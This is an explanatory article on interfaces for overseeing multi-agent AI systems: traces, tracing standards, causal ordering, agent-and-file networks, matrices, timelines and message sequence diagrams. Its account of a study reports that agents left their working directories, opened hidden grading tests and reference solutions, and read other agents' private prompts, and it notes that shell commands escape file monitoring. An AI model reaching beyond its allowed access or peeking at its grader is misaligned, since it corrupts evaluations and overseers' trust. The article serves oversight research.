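# Interfaces for monitoring how many AI agents communicate and coordinate

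## What are these interfaces, and why is a chat log not enough?

Interfaces for monitoring AI agents help a person follow what several AI programs are doing and what they send each other. They include timelines, message diagrams, network graphs, layered summaries, and workspaces that look like an office or a small town. All of them use a record of events from the agents' run, but they differ in which parts they show.

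An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper on AI programming tools, describes how the model calls tools to read and write files, run commands or run tests until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls per request, so one typed instruction can set off about twenty actions before the person gets an answer.

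A trace is the recorded sequence of these events. Claude Code and Codex both save one by default, with a timestamp on every event. It contains the user's messages, the text the agent shows the user, and each tool call and its result. It also marks where the model reasoned, but Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the reasoning, so people who open the file cannot read it.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on a shared task or in a shared environment and can affect one another. The overseer is the person who watches them in order to understand, correct or stop them, often a programmer with several windows open. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly run coding agents side by side. They most commonly ran three sessions at once, and one person described handing small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. These were early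 adopters, but coding agents in general are no longer rare. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that covers 3.2 million users and 761 million model calls.

### Four common arrangements

What there is to watch depends on which agents can reach which. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, take over four arrangements from earlier work:

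- **Hierarchical.** Agents form a tree, and those higher up delegate to those below. In MDAgents, a medical system, a moderator recruits clinician agents from different specialties to suit the case.
- **Centralised.** One agent directs all the others. Microsoft's Magentic-One has an orchestrator that gives work to a web agent, a file agent and a coder.
- **Decentralised.** Agents act on their own and talk to each other directly. In DMAS, each robot has its own language-model agent, and the agents plan by taking turns in a dialogue.
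- **Shared message pool.** Agents post to a common set of messages and take from it what they need, as in MetaGPT, which assigns agents the roles of a software company.

The arrangement affects how much a plain transcript can show. In a centralised system, the orchestrator's transcript contains most of the exchange, but in a decentralised one no single agent's transcript does. A message pool records who posted each message, but it shows who read it only if the system also logs reads. Parallel coding sessions don't fit neatly into any of the four arrangements, because each session takes instructions from the programmer and the sessions affect one another mainly through the files they edit.

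### Three agents in one log

Suppose three agents are building an online shop. Agent A looks after the catalogue, B writes the checkout and C tests. The log below is invented and in chronological order. Gaps in the line numbers stand for omitted routine events.

| Line | Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10:02:11 | A | Message to B and C: prices are in the file prices.json |
| 5 | 10:02:13 | C | Runs the existing tests; 41 pass |
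| 6 | 10:02:19 | B | Reads prices.json; a mug costs 19.90 |
| 31 | 10:05:02 | C | Message to A: two product names contain spelling mistakes |
| 32 | 10:05:04 | B | Reads the payment service's manual; amounts must be in cents |
| 33 | 10:05:09 | A | Rewrites prices.json in whole cents to avoid rounding errors; the mug is now 1990 |
| 34 | 10:05:10 | C | Opens a list of test card numbers |
| 88 | 10:11:40 | B | Writes checkout.py, which multiplies every price by 100 |
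| 89 | 10:11:42 | A | Message to C: spelling corrected |
| 90 | 10:11:58 | C | Tests checkout.py with a price of 5.00; the charge is 500 cents; the test passes |
| 91 | 10:12:03 | B | Message to A and C: checkout finished |

The finished shop charges €1,990 for a mug that costs €19.90. No line in the log is an error, and the test passed.

To explain the charge, an overseer has to work out who learned what, when, and from whom. B assumed prices were in euros because of what it read at line 6. A changed the unit at line 33 without sending a message about it, and B never reopened the file. C also assumed euros, though the log doesn't show why, and it made up its own price for the test, so the test could only confirm that B's code was correct if prices were in euros. The overseer also has to check all 54 lines between lines 33 and 88 to confirm that nothing in them informed B of the change.

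### What a linear log loses

Agents work in parallel, but a log puts their work in a single column, so neighbouring lines are often unrelated. Lines 31 to 34, for example, concern spelling, a payment manual, a change of unit and some card numbers. People who built agent systems before language models had the same problem. According to *Visualization and debugging of distributed multiagent systems*, each component has only a local view, and the user has to fit the fragments together. Separate coding sessions may not even share a log. The programmers Long and colleagues interviewed pieced the situation together from terminal windows, notes, home-made dashboards and extra monitors, and they still missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer.

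Agents also write faster than a person can read. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put adult silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, so 238 words a minute is about 5.3 tokens a second. Zhu and colleagues measured a median output of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. While generating, a single agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than a person reads, and eight agents together write 50 to 70 times faster.

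Those multiples are too high for an overseer's purposes, for two reasons. Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, and generation fills only about 41% of the time between a request and its answer. The token counts also include the encrypted reasoning, which for Codex is about 41% of all output (the two percentages are alike by coincidence). The totals that Zhu and colleagues report, 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of response time, allow a fairer estimate:

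| Output counted | One agent, tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed | Eight agents, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, while generating | 46.8 | 8.8 | 71 |
| Codex, while generating | 33.9 | 6.4 | 51 |
| Both, averaged over the whole response time | 18.7 | 3.5 | 28 |
| The same without hidden reasoning, if Claude's share equals Codex's | 11.0 | 2.1 | 17 |

Even on the lowest line, one busy agent produces text twice as fast as a person can read it, and eight produce it 17 times as fast. The figure for eight assumes that they are all working at once. Both figures leave out tool results, which an overseer needs to judge whether an agent drew the right conclusion. The median step took in 875 new tokens of input and put out 214, so the full log is much longer than the agents' own writing.

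Most people would not try to read at that pace anyway. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) studied how people watch code appear on a screen, and some participants said that very fast output was unreadable as it came and that they would rather read it once it had finished. Waiting does not reduce the amount to read, though. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data has about 44,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, which would take a little over two hours to read. A few enormous sessions pull that average up, and the median session is a single request, but an overseer most easily loses track of what is happening in long runs.

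A third difficulty is that related actions can be far apart in a log. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners about how they find out why a multi-agent system failed. All eight described reading the logs as heavy mental work, and some took notes and rearranged the material by hand to recover the agents' plan. One gave the example of several agents analysing a CT report. Their actions only make sense together, because a later action may repair an earlier failure, but related actions can appear at the beginning and in the middle of a log with nothing to connect them. One developer regularly had to infer whether the agents had done what they planned, because no event in the log recorded it.

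*AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same from interviews with eight people who were using plain text to design how agents work together. They got lost in a "text jam" that hid the relationships between agents and the dependencies between tasks. Both research groups then built a visual alternative. Sixteen interviews can establish that the problem exists, but not how much it hinders people's work in practice.

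The last gap is the one that ruined the mug. A's decision reached the shop through a file, and a chat log doesn't record that. In *Visual Execution Analysis for Multiagent Systems*, a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Kil (2002) distinguished agents that interact directly, through messages, from agents that interact through their environment, by sensing and reacting to what others have done.

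A full trace is more useful than a chat log here because it includes file reads and writes as tool calls. But it doesn't link A's write to B's earlier read, so software has to match the two by file name and time. Even that can fail, because a command can change a file without leaving an "edit" event, and running a command was the most common tool call for both agents in Zhu and colleagues' data.

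ParallelPilot, a tool built by Long and colleagues, tries to prevent conflicts before the agents start. Its planner looks for tasks that need another task's output, which must run in order, and for tasks that touch the same file, which must be kept apart. Each agent then works in its own directory, so it can't overwrite another's work. Two agents can still build on incompatible assumptions, and whoever combines their results then has to resolve the conflict.

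### Status views and interaction views

A status view displays each agent's own state. ParallelPilot's dashboard, for example, groups task cards under "Done", "Running Now" and "Next", and refreshes them about every two and a half seconds. A card glows and blinks when its agent has been inactive for a long time, has hit an error or has asked the programmer a question. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the programmer to check the result before the card moves to "Done".

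An interaction view shows the messages, handoffs, and shared files that pass between agents. Its most general form is a temporal network, a graph that records when each link occurred.

Status views and interaction views are easy to confuse because both show several agents on a screen that updates as they work. In the shop example, a status view would correctly show that three agents had finished without an error, but it wouldn't reveal the fault. An interaction view that included files would show that B read prices.json, A rewrote it three minutes later, and B didn't read it again. An interaction view limited to messages would also miss the fault. Whether a tool described as showing "interaction" would reveal such a fault therefore depends on which kinds of event it collects.

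Status views help a person notice that one agent has been waiting ten minutes for a yes or no. This is hard to see in a diagram of every exchange, and one person can follow each agent less closely as the number of agents grows.

The two also tend to be used at different times. Live monitoring, as Long and colleagues define it, means tracking agents as they work, noticing completions, errors, stalls and questions, and deciding which session needs attention. The overseer does not yet know how the run will end and has to be able to read the display at a glance. Diagnosis, as Sheng and colleagues use the term, means finding where a failure lies and what caused it. By then the run is usually over and the bad result is known, so the overseer can work backwards and spend an hour on it. The practitioners they interviewed first formed an overall picture, then located the suspicious behaviour, and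 then interpreted it in context. A blinking card helps little with these steps, and a detailed diagram of messages may take too long to read while eight agents are running.

### Visualisers before language models

Tools of this kind are older than language-model agents. Around 2000, programmers built multi-agent systems from hand-written software agents that exchanged messages in a formal language, and the platforms for building them included tools for monitoring these messages. *Developing multi-agent systems with a FIPA-compliant agent framework* (Bellifemine, Poggi and Rimassa, 2001) presented JADE, a Java platform with a graphical interface for monitoring and logging agents. The *JADE Programmer's Guide* also names a Sniffer, which captures the messages that agents send each other, and an Introspector. ZEUS, another toolkit, already separated interaction from status, with a Society Viewer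 that drew messages as coloured arrows between agents and an Agent Viewer for each agent's internal state. Kil, who complained of having to analyse thousands of messages, built a system with a relationship diagram, a flow view that could display 1,220 messages at once, and a replay. It worked from copies of messages, so it did not show what agents did to each other through their environment. Messages in the formal languages of the time could carry labelled fields for the sender, the receiver, the message type and the earlier message being answered, so a program could match a reply to its question by reading the labels. Language-model agents mostly write to each other in ordinary prose, so software often has to infer which message a reply answers.

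## How are agents' exchanges recorded and drawn as a network?

To draw an exchange between two agents, software needs a record of the event, its time, its sender and its receiver. A parent link, which identifies the operation that triggered the event, also helps. Suppose an orchestrator hands a question to a research agent, which runs a web search. The search's parent is the research agent's turn, and that turn's parent is the orchestrator's request. An overseer can follow these links from an action back to the request that led to it.

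If a message has no recorded receiver, software can list who sent it but can't draw an arrow. Even with arrows, the software needs parent links to show which request led to the search if the orchestrator made three at once.

### What tracing standards capture

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the records that running software produces. Its basic unit for tracing is the span, one timed operation with a start, a duration and usually a parent span. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for agents on its cloud platform, describes a span that covers an agent's turn, from request to response. Model calls, tool runs and approval requests nest inside it, and a subagent's work appears under the operation that invoked it.

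Tools from different makers can read each other's spans only if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model, the type of any error, and the number of input and output tokens. They also name the operations a span can represent, such as creating an agent, invoking one, calling a model or running a tool. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions also covered planning, workflows and memory by August 2026.

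The conventions are still changing. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and when Wang checked on August 21, they had the status "Development" and no official release. Vendors are building on OpenTelemetry anyway. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic had opened a public beta in October for exporting traces of Claude agents. Each agent framework still needs recording code, and adding it to a new framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work.

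An interaction view needs to show messages between agents, but neither the operations that OpenTelemetry lists nor the later ones that Wang describes include them. When an agent uses a messaging tool to write to another agent, it therefore produces a span for "run a tool", and the recipient's name is somewhere in the tool's arguments. The name of a file that an agent reads or writes is also in the arguments. Because arguments can contain personal data, some frameworks leave them out. On Cloudflare's platform, the Think framework omits them unless the developer turns them on, while the Flue framework stores them by default. With Think's default setting, an overseer could see that an agent had used its messaging tool at 10:05, but not which agent it wrote to.

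Parent links suit hierarchical or centralised teams, where delegating is a kind of call, so the tree of spans is a fair picture of who gave work to whom. They are less useful when agents talk as equals, because the agents' turns appear side by side with no parent links between them.

### Why time order is not causal order

A timestamp comes from the clock of the machine that recorded the event, and two machines' clocks rarely agree exactly. In the previous section's online shop, agent A rewrote the price file in cents at 10:05:09. If B had reopened the file one second later, on a machine whose clock ran two seconds slow, the log would show B's read at 10:05:08, before the change, and an overseer would wrongly conclude that B had seen the old prices.

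Perfect clocks would not remove the problem, because one event can follow another without being caused by it. At 10:05:04 B read in the payment service's manual that amounts must be in cents, and five seconds later A switched the prices to cents. A did this to avoid rounding errors and had heard nothing from B, although the timing suggests cause and effect.

Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) replaced clock time with a relation called "happened before", which has three rules:

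- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Two events are concurrent if these rules don't connect them, regardless of their timestamps. B's reading of the manual and A's switch to cents are concurrent, so neither can have influenced the other through the recorded messages.

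Software can track this order with counters instead of clocks. Each process adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its own counter above the attached value. If *a* happened before *b*, *a* has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first, because the two events may be concurrent.

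Agents complicate the rules in two ways. They communicate through files, so reading a file has to count as receiving the write that produced that version, and the record needs a version number or checksum as well as a file name. An agent may also receive a message long after another agent sent it, because many agents check their messages only when they call a tool to do so. Even then, "happened before" only establishes that influence was possible, since a model can ignore a message in its context.

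### A network of agents and files

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, turned records of this kind into a temporal network. Formally it is a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where the nodes *V* are the agents together with every file they touched. The links *E* have a direction, and there are three types:

- a message runs from one agent to another;
- a write runs from an agent to a file;
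- a read runs from a file to an agent.

Each link has a timestamp, a size in bytes and the number of tokens used. Files are drawn as nodes, which is unusual. Any number of agents can read a file after it is written, in any order, so an arrow from writer to reader would misrepresent the exchange.

The shop example now has a fourth agent, D, which joins late to write the customers' receipts. The sizes and costs are also invented.

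| No. | Time | From | To | Type | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01:50 | A | prices.json | write | 2,400 | 800 |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | A | B | message | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 10:02:11 | A | C | message | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 10:02:19 | prices.json | B | read | 2,400 | 60 |
| 5 | 10:05:02 | C | A | message | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 10:05:09 | A | prices.json | write | 2,300 | 780 |
| 7 | 10:06:30 | prices.json | D | read | 2,300 | 50 |
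| 8 | 10:08:20 | D | receipts.py | write | 1,800 | 500 |
| 9 | 10:08:41 | D | A | message | 60 | 15 |
| 10 | 10:11:40 | B | checkout.py | write | 3,200 | 900 |
| 11 | 10:11:42 | A | C | message | 40 | 10 |
| 12 | 10:12:03 | B | A | message | 40 | 10 |
| 13 | 10:12:03 | B | C | message | 40 | 10 |

B and D both read prices.json, and without times their arrows would look the same. The times show that A's second write came between the two reads. B charges €1,990 for the mug, while D reads 1990 as cents and prints a receipt for €19.90.

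The token counts are rough. Claude Code, which ran the agents in the study, reports tokens per turn rather than per tool call, so Destefanis and Aste divide a turn's output tokens evenly among its calls. If B's turn at 10:02 produced 120 tokens and made two calls, they assign 60 tokens to the read. They estimate a message's token count from its length, at about four characters per token.

Density is the share of possible directed links between agents that were used. In a team of *n* agents, each can write to *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links. With four agents, that makes 12. The seven messages in the table use six different links, because A wrote to C twice, so the density is 6/12 = 0.5. Density doesn't account for files, so it would be the same if B had reread the prices in time.

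An all-to-all team of four has 12 links, a team of eight has 56 and a team of 16 has 240. Each doubling of the team multiplies the links by more than four, so people expect large teams to be overwhelmed by their own messages.

This density counts two agents who exchanged a single greeting the same as two who negotiated for an hour. To identify lasting contacts, Destefanis and Aste connect two agents only if one sent the other at least two messages. In the shop, only A and C meet this threshold, so they have one lasting partner each, and B and D have none. The average is 0.5 lasting partners per agent, out of a possible 3.

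### What 2,146 runs showed

Destefanis and Aste gave teams of agents two kinds of programming task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one Python function into four parts and distributed them among the agents, without telling any agent who held which part. In the chained task, each agent was assigned one or more consecutive steps of a pipeline and knew only its own steps and the name of the one before. Some teams also received two contradictory versions of a rule.

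Teams had one, two, four or eight agents, with 16 in one extension of the chained task. Either all the agents were equal, or the prompt named one as coordinator. Sharing information through files was forbidden, allowed or mandatory. Most combinations ran ten times, and a fixed set of tests graded every result. Including pilots and checks, there were 1,902 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another 244 runs repeated the most important conditions in a sealed environment.

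**First contacts.** On the chained task, the number of messages grew nearly with the square of team size (an exponent of 1.92). On the distributed task, with files allowed, the average rose from 6.1 messages with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight, but the number per possible link fell from about three with two agents to 1.27 with eight. Much of the growth came from agents contacting one another for the first time. In one batch of distributed runs, 90% of the pairs that ever communicated had done so by a fifth of the way from the first message to the last. In another batch, teams of eight didn't reach 90% until about three fifths of the way. The network doesn't include what the messages were about.

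The timing of agents' messages affects when an overseer should look at the graph. A live network graph of a healthy team may fill with lines in the first minutes and then change slowly. A graph that combines all the messages from a run will look much busier than the team was for most of it.

The number of messages stopped growing in the largest teams. On a chain of 16 steps, teams of four, eight and 16 agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents eventually stops increasing the number of messages because the team switches to broadcasts, which are messages sent to everyone at once. When the team grew from eight to 16 agents, messages to a named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, and broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

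That conclusion holds for messages sent but not for messages received. One broadcast reaches seven other agents in a team of eight and 15 in a team of 16. If every agent collects every message, the total received rises from about 121 in the smaller team to about 522 in the larger one, or from 15 to 33 per agent. Software can likewise draw a broadcast in the larger team as one event or as 15 arrows, and the two pictures of the same run will look very different.

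**Dense and sparse teams.** The two tasks produced networks of different shapes. The table gives the average number of lasting partners per agent. The density of lasting contacts is this average divided by the largest number of partners an agent could have. Clustering is the share of pairs of an agent's partners who are also partners of each other, and it needs at least three agents.

| Task | Agents | Lasting partners | Largest possible | Density | Clustering |
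|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Distributed | 4 | 2.92 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Distributed | 8 | 5.47 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Chained | 2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| Chained | 4 | 1.57 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Chained | 8 | 2.99 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Chained, 16 steps | 16 | 0.28 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Agents who have to piece together one specification talk to nearly everyone, while agents in a pipeline mostly need their neighbours. Even if each agent in the team of 16 had contacted its neighbours in the chain and nobody else, the graph's density would have been 0.125, six times the measured figure. The rest of the coordination went through broadcasts and files. All 20 of these runs passed their tests, so an almost empty graph was not a sign of trouble in any of them.

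The dense graph at eight agents also needs careful interpretation, because the distributed task had only four parts. In a clean split, four of the eight agents had no part to contribute. These agents sent 62% of the messages, averaging 13.7 each against 8.4 for the agents who held a part, because they had to ask the others for everything. A display that draws busier agents as larger circles would give the largest circles to agents with no part of the specification.

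An agent needs seven direct messages to tell seven other agents something, but a single file can reach them all. On the distributed task, teams of eight that had to use files produced about 42% fewer output tokens than teams that could choose how to communicate (36% in one batch of runs and 49% in another). For teams of four, the reduction was about 25%. On the chained task, the same requirement raised output by 17% for four agents and 10% for eight. Those teams were already passing their work along in files, and the requirement only added more files. With 16 agents, it raised the tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, with no failures under either policy.

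About a quarter of the teams that had to use files on the distributed task sent no messages, so a message diagram of those runs would be blank even though the agents were exchanging information throughout. This is the best evidence so far that a view of messages alone is not enough.

Destefanis and Aste made one agent the coordinator by adding a sentence to its prompt. They then looked for a hub, an agent on which messages converge, by keeping only the links that carried significantly more than an even share of an agent's messages. In teams of eight, none of the 1,170 links passed this filter on the distributed task, and two of 1,077 passed on the chained task.

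Coordinators didn't reliably help teams succeed either. Among the sealed runs with contradictory rules, 69 of 91 teams of equals passed, as did 69 of 93 teams with a coordinator. These coordinators were only given the title in a prompt. The study didn't test systems like Magentic-One, where the software routes all work through an orchestrator, making it a hub by design.

One chain of eight steps calculated invoices. Teams of two and four agents got it right in nine runs out of ten, and teams of eight failed all ten. Every failure occurred between the step that computes the tax and the step that formats the invoice. The specification required the tax agent to pass on an unrounded figure and the formatting agent to round once at the end, but each agent had only its own half of this rule. In the smaller teams, a single agent handled both steps and could reconcile them.

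The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs without settling it. In the network, agents who discuss rounding and fail to agree look much like agents who discuss it and agree. Destefanis and Aste's claim that the graph shows which interfaces have no owner is therefore too strong. The assignment of steps to agents shows where the boundary lies, and they found the cause in the specification and the transcripts. A network that includes files can show why the mug went wrong, which was that information about a change never reached B, but the invoices went wrong even though the agents had plenty of contact.

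A check after the main runs found that agents had left their own working directories. They opened the hidden tests used to grade them in 234 runs and read the reference solution in 77. The prompts had neither suggested nor forbidden this. The sealed runs therefore replaced the hidden material with placeholder files. Agents opened the placeholder for the tests in 80% of the sealed runs, and the results about coordinators and files were the same as in the main runs.

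In one condition of the distributed task, teams of eight averaged 38.8 file reads, compared with 3.3 for teams of four, but only about 15 of the 38.8 were reads of the team's own workspace. A line chart of file reads would have suggested a sharp rise in agents sharing their work, whereas a display that marks files outside the workspace would have shown the outside reads while the agents were still running.

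Destefanis and Aste collected data on the teams of equals in two batches, using the same prompts and the same model. The number of messages did not differ significantly between batches in any of the 27 conditions on the chained task, but it did in 13 of 27 on the distributed task. In one condition, teams averaged 31.4 messages in one batch and 2.0 in the other. The number of messages grew with team size to the power of 1.76 in one batch and 2.44 in the other.

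A network drawn from one run shows only that run, and another run with the same settings may look quite different. To tell whether a graph is unusual, an overseer needs to compare it with graphs from earlier runs, which can vary a great deal when the work is loosely structured.

### What the instrument misses

The network includes a file operation only when the agent uses one of the dedicated tools for reading, writing and editing. Opening or changing a file with a shell command creates no link. In the shop, C tests checkout.py at 10:11:58 by running it, so the table has no line for that test, even though it depended on B's work.

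Destefanis and Aste put the undercount at about 0.6% of runs, but that figure covers only runs in which an agent created the finished program by command and the write went unrecorded. We can infer little from it about missed reads, which leave nothing to check against. Because coding agents run commands so often, the gap could be much larger in ordinary programming work. Recording file access in the operating system would close some of the gap, but it would also capture a large number of events from programs that read files for unrelated purposes.

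The tasks were also small and artificial, with a single correct output, and one program ran all the agents. Destefanis and Aste expect the general patterns to carry over but not the numbers. The study measured agents and did not test whether people could find a fault by looking at the networks.

### Arrows or a grid

There are two standard ways to draw such a network. A node-link diagram has a circle for each agent and an arrow for each link. An adjacency matrix is a grid with one row per sender and one column per receiver, and each cell holds the number of messages. These are the messages from the shop:

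| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

D's column is empty, so nobody wrote to D during the run. This is harder to notice in a node-link diagram, where there are simply no arrows pointing to D. But a diagram of four circles and six arrows needs no explanation, while most people have to learn to read a matrix.

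In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) tested people on seven basic tasks, such as finding the most connected node. When networks had more than about 20 nodes, people did better on most tasks with a matrix than with a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. But following a path from one node to another through others remained easier with the diagram.

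A network can reach 20 nodes with far fewer agents because files count as nodes too. Teams of eight that had to use files on the distributed task touched an average of 11.9 of them, which makes about 20 nodes in total. Density matters along with size. An all-to-all team of 16 would need 240 arrows, which a matrix handles easily because it already has a cell for every possible link. At the density of 0.02 that Destefanis and Aste found on the long chain, a team that size would have only two or three lasting contacts, and the matrix would be nearly empty.

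The patterns visible in a matrix depend on the order of its rows and columns. If they follow the steps of a pipeline, messages between neighbouring steps form a band along the diagonal, and a message that skips several steps stands out because it falls outside the band. Alphabetical order would scatter the same messages across the grid.

The exception for paths matters to an overseer because finding the cause of a coordination failure often means following a path. An overseer can see whether anyone wrote to D by checking one column of a matrix. But to find out how the change to the prices reached the receipts, they have to trace it from A to prices.json, from there to D, and from D to receipts.py. A tool for large teams therefore probably needs a matrix for the overview and arrows for the few nodes under suspicion. The comparison used general graph tasks, so it is unclear how far its threshold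 of 20 applies to agents' traces.

Neither drawing shows time by itself. Information can pass from A to C through B only if A's message to B came before B's message to C, and a picture of the whole run doesn't show that order. Designers can draw each short period of the run separately, let the overseer scrub through a replay, or give time its own axis, as a message sequence diagram does.

### Comparing the plan with the record

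A network can also show how agents are supposed to coordinate. AgentCoord, which Pan and colleagues built in 2024, draws this plan before the agents run. The user enters a goal, and a language model outlines the tasks, assigns agents to each one, and specifies how they will work on it together. At each of these three stages, the user can ask for alternatives and compare them. After the run, AgentCoord links the results to the parts of the plan they came from.

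Pan and colleagues wanted to make people's instructions less ambiguous. In one of their examples, a chemist, a patent agent and a clinical researcher "collaboratively" draft a patent application, but the strategy doesn't specify who is mainly responsible for the draft or how the three combine their opinions. People in their preliminary study tended to notice such gaps only when the result surprised them, and then added to the text until it was long and sometimes contradicted itself. A structure that requires these details can help people notice the gaps earlier. It might have helped with the invoices if someone had thought to list the rounding convention as a responsibility to assign.

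An interface can overlay the planned network on the recorded one to show where they differ. If a planned link is missing from the record, a handoff may never have taken place. An unplanned link may be a sensible improvisation, or it may be an agent reading another agent's private prompt, which happened in 129 of the main runs. A plan with a coordinator would appear as a star, and comparing it with the even traffic that Destefanis and Aste recorded would show at once that the coordinator title had no effect on who talked to whom. Researchers have long similarly compared the coordination that a project's dependencies require with the coordination recorded among its human programmers.

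The simplest measure is the share of planned links that appear in the record. Suppose that in the plan for the shop, B and D need A's prices, and C needs to hear from B when the checkout is ready. In the record, B and D both read prices.json and B wrote to C, so all three planned links appear and the score is 100%. The measure only counts links, so it doesn't detect that the shop is charging the wrong price, €1,990 for a mug.

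Adding time to the comparison would catch this. The rule would be that any agent that depends on a file must have read it after its last change, which B had not done. No such rule would help with the invoices, because the two agents on either side of the boundary could have exchanged everything the plan asked for, in the right order, and still rounded in the wrong place. An overseer has to read what the agents wrote to find that error.

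## How do timelines, message diagrams and layered summaries make a run readable?

Timelines and message sequence diagrams show time along an axis, which a network drawing lacks. A timeline has a row for each agent that shows when it was active. A message sequence diagram has a line for each agent and arrows for the messages between agents. Layered summaries replace groups of events with short descriptions that the reader can open for more detail. All three shorten the record of a run by leaving things out, so an overseer needs to know what each one omits.

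### Timelines

To draw a timeline, software needs each event's agent, start time and duration. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives each agent a horizontal lane in its Agent Timeline, under a summary of the run's duration, model calls, tool calls, retries and failures. *Agent Graph & Path*, documentation for the open-source monitoring platform OpenSearch, describes an older layout with a bar for every span. The bar's width is proportional to the span's duration, and its indentation shows how deeply the span is nested.

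This timeline shows part of the online shop's run. It follows agents A, B and C until B writes the checkout, and skips the minutes between events.

| Agent | 10:01 | 10:02 | 10:05 | 10:11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes prices.json | Messages B and C | Rewrites prices.json | |
| B | | Reads prices.json | Reads payment manual | Writes checkout.py |
| C | | | Messages A | |

On a full timeline, an overseer can easily spot overlapping work, a row that stays empty for ten minutes or a bar much longer than its neighbours. A timeline adds history to a status view, but nothing in it connects A's rewrite at 10:05 to the code B wrote six minutes later. Real timelines also tend to have vaguer labels than this table. OpenSearch colours spans by type of operation, and all tool calls are purple, so A's rewrite and B's reads would look alike until the reader opened them.

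*AgentTrails* (2026) presents a tool that reconstructs the missing links between steps from the log.

Some timelines leave out duration too. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes a tool for single coding agents that draws each step as a small rectangle, in order from left to right, however long the step took. A ten-minute wait doesn't show, but patterns in the sequence are easy to see. Rules tag each step as discovery, reading, writing or execution, based on the command or tool the agent used, and each tag has its own row.

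Kawamoto and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same bug with the same prompt. In one run, the agent repeatedly tested its edits. In another, it attempted a similar repair but never tested its edits, which a reviewer could not have learned from the finished code. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate the tool. They have not yet measured how accurate the tags are or whether the timeline saves people effort.

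### Message sequence diagrams

Here are the same events as a message sequence diagram, with time running downwards. The price file has its own line, and a circle marks an event that involves no other line.

```
            A         prices.json         B              C
            |              |              |              |
10:01:50    |----write---->|              |              |
10:02:11    |-----------message---------->|              |
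10:02:11    |------------------message------------------>|
10:02:19    |              |----read----->|              |
10:05:02    |<------------------message------------------|
10:05:04    |              |              o reads manual |
10:05:09    |----write---->|              |              |
10:11:40    |              |              o writes code  |
```

Engineers use message diagrams to specify communication protocols, and the International Telecommunication Union standardizes them as "message sequence charts". *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) defines a chart as an ordered list of events for each agent, plus pairs that match each send to its receipt. If messages between two agents always arrive in order, software can find the pairs by counting, pairing the first message A sends to B with the first one B receives from A,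 and so on. Counting fails when an agent skips messages or reads them out of order, so the record must then include message identifiers.

Without the line for prices.json, three arrows would disappear, and the rest would look like the work of a healthy team.

A vector clock shows whether one event could have influenced another. Neither an event's height in the diagram nor the single counters described earlier can establish this. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent, adds one to its own counter at each event, and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. The receiver compares that list with its own and keeps the higher value for each agent. One event could have influenced another exactly when none of the counters recorded at the first is higher than the matching counter at the second, and at least one is lower.

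Suppose that files carry these lists too, that agents read messages at once, and that A's message to B and C counts as one event. With entries in the order A, B, C, the list is (4, 0, 2) when A rewrites the prices and (2, 4, 0) when B writes the checkout. Each list is higher than the other in at least one position, so the events are concurrent and B's code cannot reflect the new prices. B's list also shows that B had information from only A's first two events, and the rewrite was A's fourth.

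*Visualizing Distributed System Executions* (Beschastnikh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes ShiViz, a tool designed for conventional programs that run across several machines. ShiViz draws message diagrams from logs that contain vector clocks, and merges consecutive events that involve no communication into one numbered circle. The reader can hide a machine, show only the machines that communicated with a chosen one, or search for a pattern such as a request without a reply.

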